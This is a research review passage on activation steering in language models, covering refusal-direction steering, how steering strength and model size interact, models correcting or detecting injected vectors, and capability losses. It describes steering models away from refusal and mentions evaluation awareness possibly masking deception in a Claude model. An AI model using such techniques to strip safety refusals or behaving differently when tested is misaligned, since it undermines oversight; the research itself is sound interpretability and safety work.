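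Finlayson and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B Instruct why the sky is blue and moved the activation at the first token of its answer into the refusal basin. The model refused to answer, and the activations at later tokens fell into the refusal basin without further steering. Developers usually apply a weaker refusal vector at every token. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that one strong push might be less intrusive, but they didn't compare the side effects.

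They then tested whether basins could help choose the steering strength. In Llama 3.1 8B, English, Chinese and Greek text occupied separate basins, and the English basin was by far the largest. The researchers steered English text towards Chinese and checked whether the most likely next token was Chinese. Their adaptive method finds the next basin separately for each token and steers just far enough to reach that basin's slowest point. The table compares this method with fixed strengths and with the best strength for each token, found by trying many and checking the results. Tokens that belong to no particular language, such as punctuation, make up the rest.

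| How the strength was chosen | Chinese, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, other web text | Non-Chinese, other web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Fixed, tuned on Wikipedia | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best for each token | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

Most of the improvement over the untuned vector came from tuning a single strength. The adaptive method added 1 percentage point of Chinese tokens on Wikipedia and 3 points on other web text. The paper's headline figures, a 19% reduction in non-Chinese tokens and a 4% increase in Chinese ones, are relative changes on the other web text. Even so, the method worked without tuning on examples, and its advantage was larger on text unlike the tuning data. This supports the view that the right strength varies from token to token. The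 experiment covers one pair of languages and doesn't show whether adaptive steering harms other abilities less.

### Why one safe strength says little about the next

A plateau makes the effect of steering grow unevenly with strength. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) steered 11 models towards 12 concepts, such as joy and evil. As strength increased, the share of answers showing the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, changing little at first, then rising rapidly, then levelling off. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) also reports that the effect isn't proportional to strength. Steering more strongly can even reduce the intended effect. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), most traits peaked at low to moderate strengths and then weakened, while coherence fell throughout.

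Tests at low steering strength can miss a side effect that follows the same kind of curve. Suppose, as an invented example, that a side effect appears in a share 1/(1 + e<sup>−2(s − 5)</sup>) of answers, where *s* is the steering strength. The share is 2% at strength 3, 12% at strength 4, 50% at strength 5 and 88% at strength 6. A developer who tested strength 3 and assumed that the risk grows in proportion to strength would expect about 4% at strength 6.

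Plateaus aren't completely flat, however. Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed that in a simplified model, any steering raises the average prediction loss. For weak steering, the increase grows with the square of the strength, so doubling the strength quadruples the increase. They found the same U-shaped curve around zero strength when they steered real models on a million tokens of web text. Individual texts could still show sudden jumps, because jumps at different strengths average out to a smooth curve. A small rise in average loss could therefore come from large changes on a few texts.

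The response may be uneven partly because later layers oppose the change. Their opposition seemed to reach a limit in the counterweight experiments. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, a layer opposed the previous layer's output more strongly as the researchers amplified that output, but the opposition began to weaken once they had more than doubled it. Later layers also cancelled the signal almost completely in some directions and reinforced it by about half in others.

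Steering is useful only if the target behaviour appears at a lower strength than serious side effects do. As with damping, a wider plateau doesn't help if it raises both thresholds by the same factor.

### Are plateaus wider in larger models?

Neither of the two detailed studies shows whether activations can be pushed further in larger models before the output changes. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested only one model from each family. They also set a separate threshold for each pair of directions, so their angles don't give a common measure of plateau width. Finlayson and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

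The closest comparison within model families comes from an early report by Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. For 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages, they gradually replaced one passage's activation with the other's in OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion. In both families, the output changed more abruptly in the larger models.

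This measures how steep the edge of a plateau is, not how far away it is. Depth may also explain some of the result, since OLMo-7B has 32 layers, OLMo-1B has 16, and plateaus sharpen with every layer. The two larger Qwen2 models both have 28 layers, so depth can't explain any difference between them. Longer training also made the edges steeper. Janiak and colleagues mention that Gemma was an exception to their general findings.

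Larger models might have narrower plateaus. In Qwen2-0.5B, the output changed gradually between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", as if both phrases belonged to the same region. In larger Qwen2 models, similar phrases behaved more like unrelated ones. Janiak and colleagues suggest that more capable models make finer distinctions. If so, a larger model may divide the same space into more regions, and steering could push an activation to the edge of its region sooner. If the edges are also steeper, a developer would have less warning when increasing the steering strength.

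Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, steered two sizes of Gemma-2 with SAE latents related to refusal and measured the lowest strength that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. At layer 20, the median was 3 in both the 2-billion and the 9-billion-parameter model, but 12% of latents in the smaller model never reached the target, compared with 3% in the larger one. Layer 20 is 77% of the way through the smaller model and only 48% of the way through the larger one. At about 85% of the way through each, the larger model was harder to steer: 46% of its latents missed the target, compared with 27% in the smaller model. The study doesn't establish a trend with size in either direction, because the result depends on which layers are compared and the same raw strengths were used in both models without adjusting for the length of their activations.

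Latents that pointed in nearly the same direction as many others tended to need less steering strength to produce a refusal. Khan and colleagues suggest that steering with one of these also activates similar latents, which help produce the refusal. Steering with a low-threshold latent could therefore have more side effects, but the study didn't measure them.

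## Are larger models easier or harder to steer?

Researchers disagree about whether steering works better or worse on larger models. One study found that steering has less effect as models grow, and another found that it has more, but neither scaled the steering vector to the length of the activations. A third study did, and found no clear trend across models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models may be better at recovering from steering partway through an answer, though the main evidence comes from a single 70-billion-parameter model.

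### A shrinking effect in Llama 2

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat towards and away from refusing harmful requests. They built difference-of-means vectors from two-option questions, such as one where a user asks for help stealing money and the model can either decline or offer tips. They added the vector to each layer separately and measured how much the probability of the refusing answer changed.

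The largest change they could produce fell as the models grew. They summarised the decline with the curve

*y* = 0.081 + 2.4*e*<sup>−0.42*x*</sup>,

where *y* is the peak effect and *x* is the number of parameters in billions. This gives about 0.21 at 7B, 0.09 at 13B and 0.08 at 70B. Nearly all of the decline therefore comes between the two smaller models, and the 70B model is barely harder to steer than the 13B one.

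A formula with three adjustable constants can pass through any three steadily falling points, so the curve's good fit is not evidence that the curve is right. The curve also fails outside the range of the data. Below about 2.3 billion parameters, it predicts that steering changes a probability by more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible.

The study covers only one behaviour, refusal, which makes it hard to compare model sizes. In all three models, steering away from refusal worked better than steering towards it. Ali and colleagues suggest that safety training had already brought the models close to maximum refusal, leaving more room to reduce it than to increase it. If the larger models refused more often to begin with, this limit could make size appear to affect steering even if it doesn't, because the same change in a logit has less effect on a probability that is already high.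 Raising a logit by 1 takes a probability from 50% to 73%, but from 95% to only 98%.

Ali and colleagues scaled the steering vectors to a common length within each layer, but Raj (2026) points out in *How Far Can You Steer?* that this doesn't make strengths comparable between layers or models. If the larger models have longer activations, the same multiplier changes them proportionally less, which could explain some of the decline.

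### A growing effect in Pythia

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found the opposite trend in five Pythia models. The study used 23 simple concepts, each with two one-word answers, such as Europe or Asia. For each concept, Billa made a difference-of-means vector for one answer, added it to the model's activations on prompts that call for the other, and measured how much the first answer's probability rose.

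Billa also used the logit lens to predict which concepts would respond to steering. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to an earlier layer's activations as if that layer were the last. If the correct answer already ranks first, the layer represents the concept in a form the output can use directly. Billa predicted that a concept would be steerable if the correct answer ranked first on more than 10% of prompts at some layer.

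| Pythia model | Concepts counted as steerable | Average rise in the target's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 160M | 5 of 23 | 1.1 points |
| 410M | 6 of 23 | 3.8 points |
| 1B | 7 of 23 | 2.2 points |
| 2.8B | 9 of 23 | 3.0 points |
| 6.9B | 9 of 23 | 3.7 points |

The number of steerable concepts rises up to 2.8 billion parameters and then levels off, but this number is predicted from the logit lens, not measured by steering. The measured effect, in the last column, is about three times as large at 6.9B as at 160M. However, the 410M model already matches the largest one, so there is no upward trend without the smallest model.

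Concepts can also pass the 10% threshold while barely responding to steering. In Gemma-2-2B, the distinction between odd and even numbers passed easily, at 27%, yet steering raised the target's probability by less than 1 percentage point. The vector didn't point towards the word "odd" in the model's output. In the Pythia family, the lens predicted the size of the effect better in larger models, with the rank correlation rising from 0.42 to 0.86. A developer may therefore be able to predict more easily what will work in a larger model, even if steering is no stronger there.

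### Clearer concepts, but more layers to cross

Both trends could be real, because at least two things determine how well a vector works. For a modest push, roughly,

effect ≈ strength × alignment × share that survives.

Alignment is how strongly the vector's direction favours the target once it reaches the output. If larger models represent concepts more distinctly, alignment should increase with size. For example, a vector for continents raised the target's probability by 77 points in Llama-3.1-8B and by 20 points in Gemma-2-2B, but these models differ in more than size.

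How much of a steering vector's signal survives depends on the layers after it. Ali and colleagues suspect that larger models "drown out" the vector because they do more computation after it is added. Steering worked best about 40% of the way through each Llama 2 model, leaving about 19 later layers in the 7B model, 24 in the 13B and 48 in the 70B. If each of those layers removed 2% of the remaining signal, 68% would survive in the 7B model, 62% in the 13B and 38% in the 70B.

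If depth alone caused the decline, it would be small from 7B to 13B and large from 13B to 70B, but the fitted curve shows the reverse. Damping could still contribute, but something else must explain most of the decline, such as the models' starting refusal rates or the unmatched strengths.

The choice of layer may partly explain why the two studies disagree. In Gemma-2-2B, Billa's vectors for facts worked only late in the network and had almost no effect at the middle layer. A vector added that late passes through few remaining layers, so its effect depends mainly on alignment. A vector added 40% of the way through undergoes much more processing, including any opposing gains.

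### What happens when strength is matched

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) made a fairer comparison. They steered 17 models, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, towards 24 concepts such as Paris, Einstein and freedom. They measured how much each steering vector raised the log-probability of words related to its concept, compared with words related to a control. For example, on neutral prompts, the Paris vector had to raise the log-probability of Paris words more than Tokyo words, a Tokyo vector had to do the reverse, and random vectors had to do neither.

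The first test of the Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, took some common shortcuts. It used unscaled vectors with the same multiplier and relative layer in every model, and measured only the probability of the first target token. The effect rose steadily with model size. But the unscaled vectors ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation's length, with no consistent relation to model size, so the relative strength of the intervention differed between models.

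For the main comparison, Wu and colleagues set the strength as a fraction of the activation's length. They chose the best layer and strength for each model using some of the concepts and tested those settings on the rest. The effect rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.73. Across the whole range from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, that adds up to about 1.4, compared with an average effect of about 12.

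Matching strength this way makes sense because equal multipliers can turn activations by different angles, and so change the represented concept by very different amounts. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, found that simple classifiers could recognise truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from an activation's direction almost as well as from the full activation, but hardly at all from its length alone.

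The looser measure also contributed to the false trend, along with unmatched strength. Even with the unscaled vectors and fixed layer, the rise was no longer statistically significant when Wu and colleagues used their stricter measure, though the interval of −0.02 to 0.62 only just included zero. The choice of layer mattered as well. With a fixed layer two thirds of the way through and a fixed relative strength, the share of concepts that passed all the controls was 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25% from the smallest model to the largest, which could be mistaken for a collapse with size. With a separate choice for each model, the shares were 71%, 100%, 79%, 79% and 75%, and every model did best about 80% of the way through.

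The result doesn't rule out an effect of size. The interval accounts for the choice of concepts but not for differences between training runs, which look much larger than the trend. For example, Qwen3-1.7B scored 17.2 and Qwen3-4B scored 6.9. Wu and colleagues estimate that ruling out a rise of 0.3 per doubling would take three to four times as many concepts or models.

Steering also worked in every larger model tested, including two with at least 70 billion parameters, but its effect was usually weaker than in a smaller model from the same family.

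| Family | Smaller model | Effect | Larger model | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 11.0 | 70B | 4.5 |
| Qwen3 | 14B | 13.1 | 32B | 4.9 |
| Mistral | 8B | 7.0 | 24B | 5.5 |
| Gemma 2 | 9B | 21.0 | 27B | 22.9 |

The decline at large sizes could be real, but Wu and colleagues may also have missed the best setting there. They tried 15 combinations of layer and strength in the smaller models and only six in the larger ones. They also ran the larger models at reduced precision, but that is a less likely explanation because Qwen3-32B scored about the same at 8 and 16 bits.

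These scores measure how readily a model mentions a concept, which may not carry over to behaviours such as refusal. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes steering outcomes as brittle across methods, models, prompts, concepts and strengths. A comparison of two sizes on one behaviour could therefore easily give a different result with another vector.

### Recovering while the steering is still on

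These experiments all measure the model's next prediction, but a model can correct itself over a longer answer. McKenzie and colleagues studied this in five models by asking practical questions and adding the direction of an unrelated SAE latent at every generated token. For example, they steered the model towards body positions while asking it how to calculate a probability.

The researchers compared models at steering strengths that had a similar effect, rather than at the same raw strength. For each latent, they looked for the strength at which the model's first attempts scored an average of 30 out of 100 for relevance. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku then scored each answer and marked where the steered model explicitly started again, for instance by admitting a mistake.

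When steered, Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of cases and improved in 3.8%. Llama-3.1-8B and the 2B, 9B and 27B Gemma-2 models restarted successfully in fewer than 1% of answers. No model restarted in any of the 7,892 answers generated without steering. In the probability example, the 70B model wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, said it had made a mistake, and then gave a much better explanation, though it still included an irrelevant law from optics.

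Successful recovery was still rare and depended on the steering strength. It was most common slightly below the calibrated level, where the answer went visibly off topic but the model could still write coherently. Stronger steering led to repetition instead.

McKenzie and colleagues looked for parts of the 70B model that contribute to these restarts. They compared its latents on answers paired with the right question and on the same answers paired with the wrong one, and picked out 26 that differed. Setting these to zero reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% and successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing random latents with similar activity didn't reduce restarts. But most restarts still happened with the 26 latents set to zero. About half of the 26 were also more active when the answer was on topic, so they aren't simply detectors of off-topic text.

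Prompting the models to stop and get back on track if they noticed themselves going off topic had a much larger effect. In Llama-3.3-70B, restarts rose to 31.7% of answers and successful restarts to 14.8%. The prompt generally helped larger models more. A model's ability to recover therefore depends partly on its instructions.

A model can correct an off-topic answer without detecting the steering vector, because reading the off-topic text can be enough to prompt the correction. In one control, McKenzie and colleagues had the unsteered 70B model continue the off-topic beginnings of steered answers. It started again in 7% to 13.5% of cases and improved about 95% of the time. Steering made correction harder, as the steered model started again in only 2% to 3% of comparable cases and improved about half the time.

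Having on-topic text to build on accounts for about half of the improvement seen after the model restarts its answer. While the steering continued, the model's text scored 8.7 on average with no earlier text, 30.4 after a clean, on-topic passage of the same length as the correction, and 54.5 after the model's own restart. The rest of the improvement could come from the correction's particular wording or from some internal resistance to the steering vector.

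McKenzie and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of size, architecture and training. They also steered the 70B model earlier, 41% of the way through its layers, compared with about 60% in three of the smaller models. They chose this layer because recovery was clearer there, and it left more layers to process the disturbance. They steered Gemma-2-27B 48% of the way through, at a layer also chosen for its higher recovery rate, but it still recovered in fewer than 1% of answers, so steering at an early layer isn't enough on its own to produce frequent recovery.

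Training Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction made it start again more often, but the share of attempts that succeeded stayed the same. A higher restart rate therefore isn't proof of better recovery.

The experiments also favoured errors that are easy to spot. The researchers left out the more abstract latents where they could identify them from the labels, because models have trouble recognising abstract steering as abnormal. A vector that makes answers more cautious or flattering may never produce a sentence that looks wrong. If so, the kind of recovery seen in the 70B model would interfere little with such vectors and offer little protection against their side effects.

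### Do larger models detect disturbances better?

A model might also detect a disturbance without reading what it has written. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added concept vectors to Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. An answer counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected injections about 20% of the time, according to *Latent Introspection* (2026), and did best when Lindsey added the vector about two thirds of the way through the model.

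McKenzie and colleagues cite this work as evidence that introspection improves with scale. But Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its Claude models, so differences between them can't show an effect of parameter count. Two replications on open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and another Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, show that the effect also occurs outside Claude, but not how it changes with size.

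Training may matter more than size. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes work by Rivera and Africa, who trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to detect steering. The model detected 95.5% of injections with no false alarms.

It is also unclear what the models detect. Lederman and Mahowald argue that models can detect that something is unusual but often can't identify the concept, and guess a common word instead. A tendency to say yes doesn't explain all the results, though. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a test by Godet in which a model did better than chance without having to answer yes or no.

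In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of meaning by using random disturbances. They gave eight models two sentences, disturbed the activations for one with either dropout (setting a random share of values to zero) or random noise, and asked which sentence had been affected. With a strong enough disturbance, every model chose correctly at least about 80% of the time, and most reached 100%.

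The researchers also recorded two limits on the dropout rate for each model. The lower limit is the highest rate at which the model couldn't pick out the disturbed sentence. The upper limit is the highest rate at which it answered at least 95% of very easy questions about the sentences.

| Model | Lower limit (not yet detected) | Upper limit (easy questions still answered) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 6% | 46% |
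| Qwen3-14B | 10% | 46% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 10% | 52% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.2% | 52% |
| Gemma4-31B | 14% | 68% |
| Olmo3.1-32B | 26% | 66% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18% | 54% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 36% | 86% |

Larger models generally needed more dropout before they could locate it, and tolerated more before they failed easy questions. The two Qwen3 models, the closest comparison, fit this pattern. This may be because larger models damp random disturbances more, so less of the disturbance reaches the layers that produce the answer. But the models come from six families and several generations, and Qwen3.8-27B could locate dropout at a far lower dropout rate than any other model, so size can't be the only factor.

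The results were less orderly when Fornasiere and colleagues showed models a single sentence and asked whether it had been disturbed. Most models said yes more often as the disturbance grew, but Llama3.1-8B, Gemma4-31B and Olmo3.1-32B did worse. A model can detect disturbances that it does not report. Olmo could locate them accurately but rarely said yes, which the researchers traced to preference training that had made it more likely to answer no when uncertain.

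There is no good evidence that larger models detect disturbances more easily, and the dropout results suggest that a disturbance may need to be stronger for them to detect it. A model could also recognise a vector and still follow it, so detection doesn't imply resistance. Conversely, Llama-3.3-70B corrected off-topic text even when its activations contained no disturbance to detect.

### Will steering stop working?

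The online essay *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* predicts that steering by adding a single vector may soon fail on the most capable models. A weak vector will have little effect because the model recovers from it, while a strong one will make the model incoherent. If the gap between the minimum strength that has an effect and the maximum that preserves coherence closes as models improve, no useful strength will remain.

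The essay mainly concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Developers may use steering to suppress this awareness so that the model behaves as it would in ordinary use. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus showed early signs of it in 2024. By February 2026, the testing organisation Apollo Research could not rule out that evaluation awareness was partly responsible for Claude Opus 4.6's low rate of deception. The essay suggests that resistance to steering could develop as quickly, but gives no particular reason to expect this.

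Its experiment used Google's Gemma 3 models. The author asked what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon) and steered the models towards "owl" with a vector made from the words "owl" and "hawk". Five programming questions checked general ability. Smaller models gave the wrong answer while they could still program, but the larger ones became incoherent before they called the bird an owl. The author then tested two more questions on the three smallest models, and the useful range of steering strengths again narrowed with size.

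Steering a model towards a false answer to a factual question is probably hard. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) found that steering Llama 3.1 8B towards personality traits worked slightly better than prompting for them, scoring 90.8 out of 100 compared with 87.9. For imitating public figures, which requires specific knowledge, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. The essay's author accepts that false facts may be unusually difficult but is more worried by the difference between model sizes.

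That difference could simply arise because larger models favor the correct answer by a larger margin, which the vector has to overcome. In the discussion below the essay, the author suggests that larger models also recall facts through more layers and with more redundancy, so a single vector can't easily override them. Such duplicate carriers would protect an answer, but they wouldn't necessarily make it harder to change a model's tone, or even an uncertain guess such as whether a conversation is a test.

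One commenter instead argues that self-repair makes models resist steering. The existing evidence doesn't support this as an explanation for the effect of size, because larger Pythia models repaired a smaller share of the damage than smaller ones did.

Other commenters object that the experiment used the simplest kind of steering. One had tested a weight-based method on Gemma 3 models with up to 12 billion parameters and saw no clear limit as model size increased. The author replies that safety would then depend on finding new methods as fast as models improve, which is a weaker position than having one method that keeps working.

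Simple vectors still affect some very large models. Wu and colleagues tested two models with at least 70 billion parameters, and simple vectors worked in both. Billa cites Sofroniew and colleagues, who found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that influence its behaviour. These results suggest that steering does not generally fail in large models, but neither shows that the useful range of steering strengths stays wide. That also depends on how strongly a large model can be steered before its other abilities suffer.

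## Does steering cost larger models less capability?

In the most direct comparison, steering reduced accuracy by fewer percentage points in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than in an 8-billion-parameter one. This is weak evidence that larger models lose less capability from steering, because other reasonable ways of measuring the same loss show no difference or favour the smaller model. The steering method seems to matter more than model size. In a test of 19 steering methods, none had a stronger effect than prompting without also causing more side effects.

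### Steering Llama at two sizes

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that steers models with SAE latents. Given a request such as "be funny", the tool generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds latents that distinguish them, and chooses a value for each latent. The researchers used it on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B with 14 requests for behaviours ranging from concise and direct to misleading and ambiguous.

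Each model answered 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject, and reasoned in writing before choosing an answer. GPT-4o-mini scored the reasoning from 1 to 5 for the requested behaviour and for coherence. The researchers compared steering with an unsteered control, with a prompt that stated the request, and with steering and prompting together.

| Model | Condition | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
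|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Control | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| 8B | Prompting | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| 8B | Steering | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| 8B | Both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| 70B | Control | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| 70B | Prompting | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| 70B | Steering | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| 70B | Both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

Steering reduced accuracy and coherence in both models. The steered 70B model still answered more questions correctly than the unsteered 8B model.

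### Percentage points, errors or odds

Whether the 70B model tolerates steering better than the 8B model depends on the measure. Compared with the control, accuracy fell by 12.1 percentage points in the 70B model and 17.8 in the 8B model. But wrong answers became 83% more common in the 70B model (from 14.5% to 26.6%) and about 50% more common in the 8B model (from 35.9% to 53.7%). The odds of a correct answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) fell by about half in both.

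| Measure of the loss | 8B | 70B | Model that looks more tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points of accuracy lost | 17.8 | 12.1 | 70B |
| Fall in the number of right answers | 28% | 14% | 70B |
| Growth in the number of wrong answers | 50% | 83% | 8B |
| Fall in the odds of a right answer | 52% | 53% | Neither |

The best measure depends on how steering causes errors. Suppose it spoils a random share of answers, however easy the question. The number of right answers then falls by that share, and the table would mean that steering spoiled twice as large a share in the 8B model. Suppose instead that steering makes every question harder by the same amount. A common statistical model of test scores is

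log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = ability − difficulty,

where *p* is the probability of a right answer. Steering lowered the left-hand side by 0.73 in the 8B model and 0.76 in the 70B model. On this view, it cost both models about the same amount of ability.

Steering clearly spoiled some answers. Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model didn't mark its choice in the required format, which happened mostly in incoherent responses. However, the correlation between coherence and accuracy was only about 0.3 in both models, so incoherence probably doesn't explain the whole loss. Knowing what share of the wrong answers had no marked choice would help to separate incoherent writing from lost knowledge.

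The best measure also depends on how the model is used. The drop in percentage points gives the number of extra mistakes per hundred questions, but a developer who chose the larger model because it is rarely wrong may care more that its errors nearly doubled.

The larger model has a clearer advantage on coherence. Both models started near the top of the scale, and steering lowered the score by 2.33 points in the 8B model and 1.05 in the 70B model.

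### The cost of each point of behaviour

None of these measures takes account of how much the behaviour changed. Steering raised the behaviour score by 0.56 points in the 8B model and 0.48 in the 70B model. The accuracy lost per point of behaviour gained was therefore

- 17.8 / 0.556 = 32 percentage points in the 8B model
- 12.1 / 0.482 = 25 percentage points in the 70B model.

By this measure, the larger model lost about a fifth less accuracy when steered. But the result reversed when the prompt also stated the request. The 8B model then lost 10 percentage points of accuracy for each point the behaviour score rose, and the 70B model lost 27, mainly because the score rose much less in the larger model.

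The effects of steering also varied widely between requests. Answers to exam questions are already formal and analytical, so requests for a professional or technical style had little room to raise the behaviour score. Requests for humour or emotion typically raised it from about 1 to between 4 and 5, and caused some of the largest drops in accuracy. The 70B model lost less accuracy than the 8B model on average, but its worst case was at least as severe. Steering the 8B model to be educational reduced its accuracy to 24.7%, the lowest reported for that model, compared with 66.1% for the control. Steering the 70B model to be motivational reduced its accuracy to 36.3%, about 49 points below its average control score.

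Other differences between the models could explain the gap. They come from different Llama releases, and Auto Steer uses a separate autoencoder for each. One autoencoder may have cleaner latents or act at a different relative depth. Sprejer and colleagues also used only the default steering strength, and they suggest this could explain why the 8B model lost more capability. They found that steering differed significantly from prompting within each model, but they didn't test whether the loss differed between the two sizes.

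### Exam scores can miss incoherent writing

A model can still score well on a benchmark at a steering strength that makes its ordinary answers incoherent. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from six personas, such as evil, humorous and passionate. For five of the six, MMLU scores fell by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths where coherence had collapsed. Perplexity didn't reliably track the collapse either. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, fell modestly, but only at strengths higher than those that made the answers incoherent.

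Sprejer and colleagues had found a loss of 17.8 points on MMLU in the same Llama model. The two studies used different vectors and steering strengths, but the answer format may also matter. Sprejer and colleagues made the models reason in writing, so steering could disrupt many tokens. Izawa and colleagues steered only the response, so if a model answered with a single letter, steering had little chance to cause errors. An MMLU score under steering is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long the answers were.

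The damage also depended on where Izawa and colleagues steered. They traced the personas to three attention heads in a single layer of each model. When they steered only those heads instead of the whole residual stream, they could produce the personas with much less loss of coherence.

### Selective steering in larger models

The method also makes a large difference in a 70-billion-parameter model. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B system prompts that told it to conceal its mistakes or to be cold towards distressed users. They then steered it back towards honesty or compassion.

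To find the steering direction, they trained a classifier to distinguish activations from good and bad responses. This gave them a direction *v* of length 1 and a threshold *m*. An activation's position along the direction is *ρ* = *h* · *v*, and the classifier treats positions below *m* as bad. The researchers compared three methods:

- Fixed steering adds the same vector to every token.
- Target steering changes only activations below the threshold, and moves them all to the same position *s* among the good responses: *h′* = *h* + (*s* − *ρ*)*v*.
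- Mirror steering also changes only activations below the threshold, but pushes each one in proportion to its distance from it: *h′* = *h* + 2*α*(*m* − *ρ*)*v*. At *α* = 1, the activation ends up as far above the threshold as it was below.

A language model scored honesty and compassion from 0 to 100. The table shows how much each method raised these scores under the bad system prompts, and how much it lowered MMLU accuracy from the unsteered 82.2%.

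| Goal | Method | Gain in honesty or compassion | MMLU points lost | MMLU points lost per 10 points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Fixed | 51 | 13 | 2.5 |
| Honesty | Target | 53 | 16 | 3.1 |
| Honesty | Mirror | 38 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Compassion | Fixed | 53 | 7 | 1.3 |
| Compassion | Target | 50 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Compassion | Mirror | 46 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

Mirror steering had the weakest effect but caused the least capability loss, even relative to that effect. For honesty, capability loss per unit of effect differed by a factor of more than three between methods in the same model, compared with a factor of 1.3 between the two Llama sizes under Auto Steer.

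In Llama-3.3-70B, target steering did badly on honesty because ordinary text, such as an MMLU question, already lay near or below the threshold, so the method steered text that needed no correction. In Qwen3.6-27B, the same method lowered the MMLU score by only about 0.6 points. Comparing the two models with this method alone would make the smaller one look far more robust.

The coherence scores barely reflected these losses. Herbster and colleagues looked for settings that kept coherence at about 90% of its normal level or higher, but steering towards honesty still lowered MMLU scores by 13 points with fixed steering and 16 points with target steering. Izawa and colleagues had found the opposite, with stable MMLU scores and incoherent text, so neither measure can replace the other.

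Both can also miss a decline in the quality of ordinary answers. In another test, Herbster and colleagues used fixed steering to counter a system prompt that told the 70B model to be abusive. At strength 3, coherence was 90.5 out of 100. But when a judge compared steered and unsteered answers to ordinary instructions, it preferred the steered answer only 6% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss. The two results come from nearby layers, 26 and 29, so the comparison is inexact.

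Damage can also build up during a conversation. Over ten turns with a simulated user in distress, coherence declined under fixed steering, and the share of repeated four-token sequences within each answer rose from about 4% to 18%. Mirror steering stayed stable. This difference would not have shown up in a test with single questions.

A large model's coherence can collapse within a fairly narrow range of steering strengths. In one experiment in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Cao, Lou and colleagues added vectors to each of the first 16 layers of Qwen3.5-27B, which is much more intrusive than steering one layer. Average coherence fell from 94 out of 100 at strength 1 to 26 at strength 3 and 4 at strength 5. The number of answers that passed the researchers' coherence threshold fell from all 313 to 63 and then to four. The researchers varied the strength in this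 way only for the 27B model, so the experiment can't show whether larger models collapse at lower or higher strengths than smaller ones.

### Do features interfere more in smaller models?

The best evidence that very small models are more fragile comes from Vu and Nguyen's *Angular Steering* (2025). They chose a plane in activation space that contains the refusal direction, and rotated each activation's component in that plane to a chosen angle. They tested 36 angles around the circle on six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

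The models with 7 to 14 billion parameters produced coherent text at every steering angle, but Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B often became incoherent over a wide range of angles. Although the prompts were in English, refusal phrases appeared at random in the output of these two models, in various languages for Llama and mainly in Chinese for Qwen.

Vu and Nguyen suggest that smaller models have to fit their features into less space. A plane meant to control refusal may then contain parts of other features, such as the choice of language, and rotating the activation in that plane would change those features too. If so, steering a larger model could change the intended feature with less effect on others.

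Because the method rotates activations, longer activations alone can't make a larger model look robust. But the size of the change still depends on how much of the activation lies in the plane of rotation, which may differ between models. The researchers didn't measure interference directly or match the models for the strength of the effect. Refusal behaviour also changed least in Gemma-2-9B, one of the larger models.

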